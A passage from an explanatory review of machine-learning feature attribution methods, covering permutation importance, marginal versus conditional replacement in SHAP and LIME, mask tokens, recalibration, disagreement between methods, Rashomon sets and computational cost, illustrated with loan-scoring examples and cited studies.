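Hooker and Mentch also compared importance measures on a real dataset of hourly bike rentals with 14 features. The standard permutation measure for random forests ranked temperature as important. Temperature ranked near the bottom when they instead shuffled a column, trained a new forest on the shuffled data and compared the two forests' accuracy. Someone selecting features with the first ranking might have kept temperature rather than the year. Nobody knows the correct ranking for these data, so the example shows only that the choice of method can change a practical decision.

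### Replacements that stay near the data

Hooker and Mentch tested four alternatives in their ten-feature simulation. One draws the new values of a feature from its distribution given the other features. Another trains a new model without the feature. The other two train a new model after either shuffling the feature or drawing it conditionally. All four produced similar rankings for all three types of model, and none ranked a feature higher because it was correlated with another.

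These alternatives to shuffling take more work, since each requires a new model for every feature, an estimate of the conditional distribution, or both. Hooker and Mentch could calculate that distribution exactly in the simulation, but they say this is very rarely possible. The alternatives that retrain also compare two models, only one of which scored the applicant.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three methods that keep the trained model. The first predicts a feature from all the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. The 60-year-old would get the age predicted for someone with 35 years of credit, plus the prediction error from another applicant's age.

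This can still produce a value outside the real range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore first convert each column to a bell curve, so that the lowest age becomes the lowest value on the curve and the median age becomes the middle. They shuffle the errors on this scale and convert the results back into ages. If the converted columns jointly follow a normal distribution (a Gaussian copula), the new rows provably have the same distribution as the real ones, but many tables won't meet that condition exactly.

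The second method uses the same conversion but takes the new values from "knockoffs", artificial columns built to imitate the correlations of the originals. The third divides a feature's range into short intervals and changes each row's value only to the two ends of the interval it falls in.

Borgonovo and colleagues tried these methods on the same ten-feature simulation. In their units, a feature with a weight of 1 should have an importance of 0.167 if it is independent of the others. With a correlation of 0.9, they calculate that each of the two correlated features should have an importance of 0.033. Ordinary shuffling gave values near 0.167 for the linear models and neural networks, and higher values for the forests. The first two methods came close to 0.033 for the linear models and neural networks, but varied more for the forests. The interval method did poorly, as one of its two scores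 ranked the features wrongly and the other treated the correlated features as independent.

However, most of the gap between 0.167 and 0.033 comes from a different definition of importance rather than from extrapolation error. Hooker and Mentch counted the linear model's ranking as correct because the weights had not changed. Borgonovo and colleagues count only the information that a feature adds to the others, and each of the two correlated features already supplies most of what the other contains. By this standard, a correlated feature with a weight of 1 is less important than an independent one with a weight of 0.5, which scores 0.044. Restricting the shuffle therefore removes the impossible rows but also changes what the score measures. Hooker and Mentch point out that none of these single-feature scores measures how important the pair is together, and they recommend removing or shuffling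 both features and retraining.

Extrapolation is easier to recognise in the Boston Housing data, an old set of 506 records with 13 features that researchers use to test predictions of house values. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that also multiplied pairs of features together, and it predicted held-out houses well. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is about 84, so shuffling this one column made the predictions much worse than giving every house the average value. The importance fell to 0.72 with the first restricted method but only to 54 with knockoffs, so the two repairs can also disagree widely.

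SHAP had the same problem. One house had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, but SHAP gave its property tax rate an attribution of 448. One of the perturbed copies of this house had a predicted value of −1,000.

Shuffling affected the other models less. It inflated the importance of two features for a neural network but left them at the top of the ranking, and it made little difference for a random forest. A forest can only average outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict −1,000. The forest also made real errors in the simulation, but they are harder to notice because its predictions look plausible.

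### What a mask token measures

Text classifiers are a particularly clear case, because perturbation methods usually replace a word with a mask token, a placeholder that may not appear in the classifier's training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ask why this should matter.

The common answer is that when removing features lowers a model's performance, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or "distribution shift", meaning that the input looks strange. Hase and colleagues, who trace this argument to Sara Hooker and colleagues, object that there is no such ambiguity for one trained model, because replacing the features changed its prediction. The output might have been different if masked inputs had been common in training, but that would be a different model.

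Their own argument starts from what people expect of an explanation:

1. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence for or against a decision.
2. It should therefore depend on the training data and the training procedure. It shouldn't depend on the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights, or on design choices that nobody meant to affect the explanation.
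3. The training data can't teach the model what to output for a kind of input that they don't contain, so the seed and the design have much more influence there.
4. An attribution compares the output for the real input with the output for a perturbed one. If the perturbed input is out-of-distribution, the attribution depends on the seed and the design too.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because people receive a different kind of information than they expect.

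Their example is a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that learns from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. Each input is one word, so replacing it leaves only the mask token, which is not in the dictionary. Suppose the classifier gives "awful" a 95% probability of being negative. If it happens to give the mask token 50%, the attribution of "awful" is 45 points. With another random seed, the mask token might get 90%, and the attribution would be 5 points, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "awful".

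This argument depends on what the reader expects from an explanation. A developer who wants to know how a specific network reacts to a mask token gets a correct answer. But the attribution is a poor guide to what the network learned from its training data, which is what most people would take it to show.

Hase and colleagues then compared five replacements on two datasets. One dataset asks whether a sentence follows from another, and the other asks whether a film review is positive. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost, on the assumption that a smaller loss means a less alien input. The five replacements were:

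- hiding the tokens from the model's attention mechanism, which passes information between positions in the text
- using the mask token
- deleting the tokens and closing the gap
- setting the tokens' internal representation to zero
- averaging the predictions over words that a second language model suggests.

Hiding the tokens or using the mask token worked best. In one comparison, using zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. In another, deleting tokens reduced it by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them.

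The suggested words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though they are meant to look realistic. This result needs some caution because Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random removals per text for the other four methods, but used only one for the suggested words. They did so because generating the suggested words is so slow. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of strangeness. If the second model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "brilliant" where the critic wrote "boring", the new review is normal, but a classifier that correctly calls it positive is marked wrong.

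### Training on perturbed inputs

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose adding perturbed inputs to the training data. Each training batch contains every text twice, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, and both copies have the same label. On the sentence dataset, this improved accuracy on perturbed texts by up to 22.9 points and removed nearly all the differences between the replacements. Hase and colleagues left out the suggested words here because using them during training would have required too much computation.

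Across six text datasets, accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points. The largest drop was about 1.5 points, and one dataset had no drop.

Some explanations looked worse after the new training. For the ordinary classifiers on the sentence dataset, a random search could usually find a few tokens that kept the model's full confidence by themselves. For the newly trained classifiers, the best tokens it found left the confidence about 15 points below the original. Hase and colleagues attribute the earlier success to the strangeness of the inputs, which makes it easier to find a combination that pushes the confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring the ordinary models just because those models seem easier to explain.

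The new training also changes what F(S) means. A classifier trained to predict the original label from a few remaining tokens learns how likely each label is given those tokens. Its output therefore approaches what conditional replacement would give, without needing a second model to fill the gaps. However, a word can now get credit for the information it carries about the missing words around it.

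Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that the seed no longer has any influence. The explanations describe the newly trained model, so a company that already uses a different model has to replace it to benefit.

### Should an explanation describe the model or the data?

In the loan example, a steady job was worth 5.6 points with marginal replacement and 1.4 with conditional replacement. Only 10% of applicants with a long credit history have no steady job, but marginal replacement treats 40% of them as having none. Such applicants are possible but rare, and marginal replacement gives them far more weight than they have in the data.

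The argument for marginal replacement is that it describes the function the model computes, whether or not the inputs are realistic. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) illustrates this with a model that returns the first of two yes/no features, f = x₁, and ignores the second. Suppose each feature is 1 half the time, the two agree 90% of the time, and both are 1 for the input we want to explain. Under marginal replacement, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

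Under conditional replacement, learning only that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. If x₁ is already known, learning x₂ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives a credit of 0.2 for x₂ and 0.3 for x₁, so x₂ gets two fifths of the total even though it has no effect on the output.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the explanation anyway, conditional replacement assigned it some importance and lowered the importance of the other features, while marginal replacement assigned it zero.

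This doesn't break the dummy axiom, because body mass index carries information about waist circumference and so changes F under conditional replacement. Sundararajan and Najmi, whom Chen and colleagues cite, proposed a stricter axiom that requires zero attribution for any feature that never changes the model's own output.

Crediting a feature that the model doesn't use is helpful for some purposes. A bank can leave ethnicity out of its model and still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes, as lenders did when they refused to serve whole neighbourhoods. According to Kumar and colleagues, Adler and colleagues think an audit should detect such indirect influence. Conditional replacement can detect it, though Chen and colleagues note that an auditor can also look for the correlation directly.

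Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal replacement for almost all uses, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management, because marginal replacement can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. The 448 for the Boston house fits this description.

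Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application, and support this with two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and set them to their averages one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the ranking from marginal replacement. But the test strongly favours that ranking, because a feature's marginal attribution in a linear model is how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its average.

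In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about biology rather than about a model. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional replacement spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal replacement did. Marginal replacement also worked better when they used an elastic net, a related model that spreads its own coefficients over correlated genes. A biologist may therefore solve the problem by changing the model instead of the explanation method.

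So for an applicant who wants to know what her bank's model does with her data, marginal replacement seems the better starting point, since it can't attribute the output to a column the model ignores. But the argument of Hase and colleagues also applies here. If the model is a neural network, its outputs for impossible applicants may depend partly on the random seed. An explanation that includes those outputs describes the function correctly but can still be a bad guide to how the bank treats real people.

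Conditional replacement avoids those applicants only if someone knows the conditional distribution. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it is usually unknown, and uses large pretrained models for tables to approximate it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that any error in the estimate carries over into the explanation. Sarpong and Commey also describe a compromise that keeps marginal replacement but averages only over completed rows that lie near the data, which requires someone to decide how near a row must be.

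People who use explanations may not share the researchers' worry about unrealistic rows. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated several versions of the Shapley value and found the clearest was one that draws each removed feature separately. Because this version ignores even the correlations among the removed features, it produces more unrealistic rows than ordinary marginal replacement does.

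### Generated replacements

Hooker and Mentch exempted LIME from their criticism because it examines the model close to a real input. For images, though, "close" can mean only that few patches are missing, and a photograph of a face with three patches blacked out is still unrealistic.

In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) replaced LIME's patches with the output of generative models to explain a classifier that sorts celebrity portraits by hair colour. They scored how unusual each perturbed portrait was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with those of 30,000 training images. A higher score means a more unusual portrait.

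| Picture | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered portraits | 413 |
| Generated by a normalizing flow | 398 |
| Generated by a diffusion model | 415 |
| Missing patches filled in by a diffusion model | 418 |
| Patches replaced by their mean colour | 423 |
| Patches blurred | 496 |
| Patches replaced by grey | 611 |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 640 |
| Patches replaced by black | 717 |
| Random noise | 1,388 |

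By this measure, a portrait with black patches was further from the training data than a photograph of an unrelated subject. The black patches also pushed the classifier's answers towards the "black hair" class, although a baseline is supposed to contain no information.

Filling each patch with its average colour scored almost as well as using the generators and took almost no computation. But a patch of similar pixels looks much the same after this change, so it removes little information.

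POMELO uses a generator to change the whole portrait at once, rather than just filling in patches, and LIME's linear model then uses how much each patch changed. All the hair can therefore change colour together, which rarely happens when patches disappear at random. The resulting explanations overlapped better with areas that people had marked by hand, which makes them look sensible but doesn't show that the classifier relied on those areas.

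A generator also reproduces the correlations in its training data. Ademi and colleagues imagine a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, so the explanation would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. This is the same problem as in the body mass index example. Ademi and colleagues accept it and describe their method as explaining the model and the data together.

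Generated replacements take longer to make. Producing 1,000 perturbed portraits took about 2 seconds with simple patches, 5 with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model. Training the generator also requires access to the classifier's training data or similar data, whereas ordinary LIME only requires running the classifier.

### Correcting the model's confidence

Another approach leaves the perturbed inputs as they are and corrects the model's outputs. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A classifier can be calibrated on ordinary photographs but not on photographs with half their patches missing. Attributions are calculated from differences between these probabilities, so errors in the probabilities carry over to the explanation.

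Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, make this precise for global explanations. They define the predictive power of a set of features S as the amount by which the classifier's average loss falls when it sees S instead of an input with everything replaced. With the usual loss for classifiers, they prove that

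predictive power = baseline bias + information − calibration error.

The information term measures how much can be inferred about the correct label from the output for S. The baseline bias measures how far the output is from the true class frequencies when every feature is replaced. A set of features can therefore look weak just because the classifier's confidence is wrong when it is given only that set.

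Decker and colleagues measured calibration error, where 0 is perfect and larger numbers are worse. For neural networks on tabular data, with values replaced by column means, the worst error across perturbation levels ranged from 0.012 to 0.863, depending on the network and dataset. For image classifiers with zeroed or blurred regions, it ranged from 0.037 to 0.418.

The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. Engineers choose the number using ordinary inputs, so it may not suit perturbed ones. For one image classifier tested on images with zeroed regions, temperature scaling increased the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306. Decker and colleagues therefore developed ReCalX, which uses a different number for each level of perturbation, measured by the share of features replaced. ReCalX reduced the worst error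 by 6.9% to 97.4%, and by at least 80% in every test on the image classifiers.

The explanations also improved. They changed less when the researchers made tiny changes to an image. In a retraining test on electricity data, removing the three features ranked highest after recalibration raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original top three.

The theory is weaker for individual predictions. Decker and colleagues prove a limit on how far miscalibration can distort a single explanation, but at 95% confidence that limit is an average squared error of 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared error cannot exceed 4 even without this limit.

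ReCalX also never changes which class the classifier ranks highest, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in order. This is deliberate, since the aim is to explain the original model. But if black patches make a hair-colour classifier predict "black hair", the recalibrated classifier still predicts "black hair", with a different confidence.

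## Does an explanation hold for another method, model or dataset?

A correct explanation of one model can still mislead someone who applies it to other models or to the people the model scores. Suppose a loan applicant learns that her income raised her score by 1 point. This doesn't show that her income would also help her at another bank, or that people with higher incomes repay their loans more often. The explanation describes one bank's model, and it should change if the bank switches to a model that uses income differently.

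*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model from learning about what it predicts. The paper notes that researchers often imply that the effects they found also exist in the world, even though they know they have only described a model.

Even for a single model, the 1 point depends on the people the bank compares her with and on the explanation method.

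### Compared with whom?

Suppose the score is f = 0.1 × income, with income in thousands of dollars, and the applicant earns 50. SHAP usually replaces feature values with values from background data, here other applicants' rows. Because income is the only feature, its attribution is her score minus the average background score. That gives 5 − 4 = +1 point if the mean background income is 40, and 5 − 6 = −1 point if it is 60.

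Both figures are correct because her income is above one group's average and below the other's. Merrick and Taly, in a 2019 paper also titled *The Explanation Game*, argue that whoever wants the explanation should choose the comparison group deliberately. A refused applicant may want to know what sets her apart from people the bank approved, in which case the average applicant is the wrong comparison.

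Some conclusions don't depend on the background. Someone who earns 55 gets half a point more than someone who earns 50, whatever the background mean is. The difference between two people's attributions is likewise independent of the background in any model that adds up a separate term for each feature, but not in models where features interact. The earlier loan model, f = 10a + 5b + 4ab, has such an interaction. If two applicants both have long credit histories but only one has a steady job, their Shapley values for the job under marginal replacement differ by 12 + 2p points, where p is the share of long credit histories in the background.

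The choice of background often makes little difference. According to *RelShap* (2026), it has a negligible effect as long as the background resembles the training data, but a skewed or manipulated background can distort SHAP substantially. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a materials study, found very similar rankings with 50, 100, 150 and 200 background rows.

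Using cluster averages of the training data as SHAP's background is a common shortcut, but it is riskier than using randomly drawn rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that cluster averages made explanations more repeatable but also changed the baseline against which predictions are compared. For a decision tree trained on credit data, the top three features differed from those under the full training data by more than the researchers' benchmark in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages, but in only 6% with random rows.

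SHAP compares an applicant with the whole background dataset, so a change in how the model treats other people can alter her explanation. *VARSHAP* (2025) simulated two datasets that differed only in how the outcome depended on the features within one group. SHAP's attributions for a point far from that group varied significantly between the datasets. This happened even when the true formulas replaced trained models, so training errors weren't the cause.

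Rounding a column also changes the comparison. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, he then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. In one version with three bands, everyone aged 44 to 90 counted as 67. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, this rounding is equivalent to explaining the same forest's prediction for a person with the rounded age, against a background of rounded ages.

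Patel tried six sets of bands for rounding the data and explained the same 120 people each time. In all six cases, Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it usually varied between runs. LIME's did so in only two, partly because LIME varied more between runs. The order of the features hardly changed under either method.

### Which method, and which settings?

In LIME, a setting called the kernel width, σ, controls how quickly a perturbed copy's weight falls with its distance from the original. When the input consists of switches, LIME's default formula gives a copy that keeps |S| of the d features the weight

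exp(−(1 − √(|S|/d))² / σ²).

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that LIME becomes occlusion as σ approaches zero, and that it returns the Banzhaf value as σ grows, because all copies then get equal weight. For the applicant with a steady job and a long credit history, the formula gives the following attributions with a zero baseline.

| Width σ | Job | Credit history |
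|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.75 | 13.1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 7.0 |

The change is larger at the bank that accepts either a job or a guarantor. For an applicant who has both, the attribution for her job rises from 0 to 0.5 as the width increases. The width therefore determines what LIME measures, as well as how well the linear model fits.

For numerical columns, the width can reverse an attribution's sign. If a score rises with income overall but falls between 48 and 52, a narrow neighbourhood around 50 gives a falling line and a wide one gives a rising line. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that such sign changes can occur in LIME for tables, and that all coefficients go to zero when the width is very small. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports this on a wine dataset, where a width of 0.1 gave every feature a coefficient of zero. It also notes that LIME for tables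 uses a width of 0.75 "with no further explanation".

In a simulation in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022), changing the width made a large difference for points near the boundary between classes but little difference for a point well inside one class. An applicant who narrowly misses a loan is near such a boundary and has good reason to ask for an explanation.

Researchers give conflicting advice about LIME's kernel width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large values, while *Green LIME* (2025) recommends small ones for highly non-linear models. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) finds no widely accepted criterion for choosing the width on real data.

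Switching to another method can change an explanation more than adjusting a setting does. In the best-known study of this, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods couldn't be compared, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

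Krishna and colleagues then measured these kinds of agreement for LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Their data covered criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They ran each sampling method until its results settled or used far more samples than usual, so sampling noise was probably not the main cause of disagreement.

For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk scores, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for multiple defendants (their rank correlations were negative). On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same patches.

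One of their measures, the share of top-five features that two methods have in common, overstates how well the methods agreed on the defendants. The data have only seven features, so any two methods must share at least three of their top five.

In a separate online study, 14 practitioners said they had met such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules, such as choosing the newer method or the one easier to implement. Five had no way to decide, and two suggested a metric such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

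Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they can measure different things. For f = 0.1 × income, the gradient is 0.1 for every applicant because it measures the change in f per unit of income. SHAP measures how far the applicant's income moves f from its average, so someone who earns 50 gets +1 if the average income is 40 and −1 if it is 60.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found that the choice of method can also change which model's explanations look more stable. They trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how far each network's heat maps overlapped between an early and a late stage of training. With one method, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap of 0.78 compared to 0.70 for DenseNet201. With another, DenseNet201 led by 0.69 to 0.64. Both methods were gradient-based,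 so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be for LIME or SHAP.

When methods agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. *XALIGN* (2026) found that two versions of SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for loan duration and credit amount in German credit data. It treats this as evidence that the explanation is robust, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. The evidence would be stronger if the methods had less in common. For example, LIME and SHAP can both query a model with the same unrealistic rows, and so make the same error.

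Developers can also train a model so that different explanation methods agree more closely. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to control the amount of disagreement during training. Closer agreement may confuse users less, but once it has been trained into the model, it is no longer an independent check on the explanation.

### Equally accurate models

As the near-duplicate columns showed earlier, equally accurate models can rely on different features. Suppose the loan table contains income twice, once from the application form (x₁) and once from a tax return (x₂). The two entries match for almost everyone. Now consider the models

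f = 0.1 × [t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₂],

where t can be any number from 0 to 1. All these models give almost every applicant the same score. For an applicant with 50 in both columns and a background mean of 40, the form gets t points and the tax return gets 1 − t.

Researchers call a collection of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If L(M) is a model's average loss and M* is the best model, the set contains every model M for which

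L(M) ≤ L(M*) + ε.

The analyst chooses the tolerance ε, and a larger tolerance admits more models.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much explanations differ between accurate models. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression, which is a linear model, on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP feature rankings only for inputs that all five models put in the same class. Over 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On census income data, one of the tree-based models relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, whereas the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor checking for reliance on sex would reach different conclusions about the two models.

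Part of this gap is a real difference between the models, since a tree, unlike a linear model, can represent interactions. But the study probably overstates how equivalent the models were. Two models can put an applicant in the same class even if one gives a probability of 51% and the other 99%. The logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79.2% compared with 82.7% for the best tree-based model. The SHAP values were exact for the trees but estimated with Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression.

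In a further test, retrained copies of one tree-based model had identical rankings. The copies were probably the same model, because this type of model uses little or no randomness with default settings, but Thackshanaramana takes the result as proof that randomness in training plays no part. Rankings varied much more between neural networks, with an average correlation of 0.55.

The size of the dataset also matters. Hwang and colleagues compared how much explanations changed when they retrained a model and when they reran SHAP with new background rows. Retraining generally changed explanations more on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on two datasets with about 45,000 rows.

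Even models of the same type, trained on the same patients, can produce different findings. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, varying how strongly a penalty shrank the coefficients and how the data were split. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for the strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 splits and never for the weakly penalised ones.

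On some datasets, explanations vary less between models. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every wine across 27 almost equally accurate models from two families. SHAP's explanations varied more between models, so LIME's consistency may come partly from its linear fit smoothing out real differences.

### Reporting a range

One response to this variation is to report how much a feature's importance varies across the Rashomon set. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes such a range, called model class reliance, which runs from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature among the well-performing models. For the applicant with two income columns, the equivalent range of attributions is 0 to 1 point for each column. The two attributions add up to 1 point in every model, so a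 claim about income as a whole holds across the set even though a claim about either column alone doesn't.

*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also accounts for variation in the data. It resamples the dataset many times, finds the good models for each sample and calculates a feature's importance in each model. The resulting distribution shows whether high importance is typical or occurs in only a few models. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) keeps only the statements on which all the good models agree. For example, if they all rank income above postcode but disagree about income and debts, the explanation ranks income above postcode and leaves income and debts unordered.

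These methods depend on finding the good models. According to *VAR* (2025), analysts can list the whole set for decision trees and for models that add up one curve per feature, but can only sample it for neural networks. A sample may be enough. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from 10,000 near-optimal trees with rankings from smaller sets, using a score that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On a banking dataset, the best tree scored −0.22 and the best 100 trees scored 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the scores were 0.71 and 0.89.

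The range also depends on which types of model the analyst includes. In *CASHomon Sets* (2026), most of the near-optimal decision trees gave one feature an importance close to 0 or 1. In a set that mixed several types of model, many of that feature's values lay between 0.25 and 0.6.

Averaging explanations across models can hide their disagreement. Bensmail simulated researchers who fit models with a range of penalties, average the attributions and report the top 50 genes. Typically, 41 of the 50 genes matched a single fitted model, but the researcher's choice of penalties largely determined which model. The gene HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated reports.

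### What to repeat before generalising

How much new work a claim requires depends on how far it goes beyond the original explanation.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Income raised this applicant's score by 1 point | The model, the background data, the method and its settings |
| Income has a similar effect on next year's applicants' scores | New explanations for those applicants, with a background that suits them |
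| Accurate models generally rely on income | Explanations from retrained models and other types of model, on several samples of data |
| A higher income makes people more likely to repay | Evidence about borrowers, such as an experiment or a causal analysis |

A feature can matter to every accurate model without causing the outcome. The models might all use a barometer reading to predict storms, but moving the needle by hand wouldn't change the weather.

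Thackshanaramana proposes a way to check whether the explanation of an individual prediction is likely to hold for other models. Several models that put the same input in the same class each have their prediction explained, and the rank correlations between the explanations are averaged. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. A bank that already compares several models before choosing one could run this check without training more. However, the thresholds come from the study's datasets, so the bank would first have to test them on its own applicants.

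## How many model calls does an explanation cost?

Each time a bank repeats an explanation with another model, background or setting, it makes more model calls, each of which runs the model once on one input. These calls take up most of the running time, so *BayLIME* (2020) concludes that the best way to speed up LIME is to make fewer of them.

Occlusion needs d + 1 calls for d features, one for the original input and one with each feature removed. LIME needs as many calls as the user chooses, often a few thousand. Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating F for all 2^d sets of features.

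| Features | Calls for occlusion | Calls for exact Shapley values | Time for exact values at 1 millisecond per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 31 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above 20 features. The table also assumes that the program stores each output and reuses it for every feature. Without storage, the number of calls is multiplied by the number of features, d, according to *llmSHAP* (2025), so ten features need 10,240 calls.

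Few tables have more than a hundred columns, but other inputs are much larger. Ten sensors that each record 100 time steps produce 1,000 values, which have 2^1000 possible subsets, a number with 302 digits. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features if each pixel counts as one. Even occlusion, with one call per pixel, then takes more than eight minutes at 10 milliseconds per call. LIME also needs more model calls, because fitting 1,000 slopes takes at least 1,000 perturbed copies unless a penalty removes most of the features.

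All these counts assume a baseline, so each set of features needs one call. With marginal replacement, each set needs one call for every background row. Suppose a network takes 10 milliseconds per call and the explanation uses 1,500 sets. The explanation then takes 15 seconds with a baseline, 10 minutes with 40 background rows, and 25 minutes with 100 rows.

Patel ran the census forest 60,000 times for each Kernel SHAP explanation, using 1,500 sets of features and 40 background rows. Each explanation took about 2.5 seconds because the forest was fast. But explaining all 16,281 people in the test data, in nine versions with three repeats each, would have taken almost 13 days, so Patel explained 120 of them. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit predictions once.

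### How sampling error shrinks

Most programs estimate Shapley values from a sample. One way is to average each feature's contributions over randomly drawn orders instead of all of them. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is

σ / √M,

where M is the number of orders and σ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution from one order to the next. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

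In the loan example with a zero baseline, the job contributes 10 points in one order and 14 in the other, so σ is 2. The typical error is 0.2 points with 100 random orders, 0.1 with 400 and 0.01 with 40,000. Sampling is unnecessary when there are only two orders, but the same rule applies to the 1,000 sensor values, where each order requires about 1,000 model calls.

An error matters when it is large relative to the gap between two features' scores. An error of 0.2 points can easily reverse the order of features that score 7.1 and 7.0, but not 12 and 7.

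The square-root rule stops holding once the sample includes most of the possible sets. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which scores the mathematical expressions in a worked example given to a language model, measured the error on an example with eight expressions. It sampled up to 5, 15, 25 or 35 sets of each size, and the relative error was 62%, 45%, 12% and 0%. The last figure is zero because no size has more than 35 sets, so the sample included all of them. The paper recommends 25 samples to save calls, but eight expressions form only 256 sets, so a program that stores the model's outputs can get the exact answer with 256 calls.

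### Do two runs give the same explanation?

With too few calls, the same method can rank the features differently when run twice on the same input and model. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 perturbed copies and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order changed between runs.

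Kernel SHAP's explanations also vary between runs. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) explained one prediction from a dataset on dry beans three times with identical settings and got a different group of four features each time. Agreement across 20 runs, with 200 sampled sets per run, was 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that every run selects the same features.

Hwang and colleagues found that even the top feature can change between runs. They trained a neural network on part of a dataset of 45,000 credit records, then ran Kernel SHAP five times on its prediction for each of 9,000 held-out records. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. The attributions changed only slightly, but many were so close in value that small changes reordered them. Explanations could be unstable even when the network was confident in its prediction. But on two smaller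 datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

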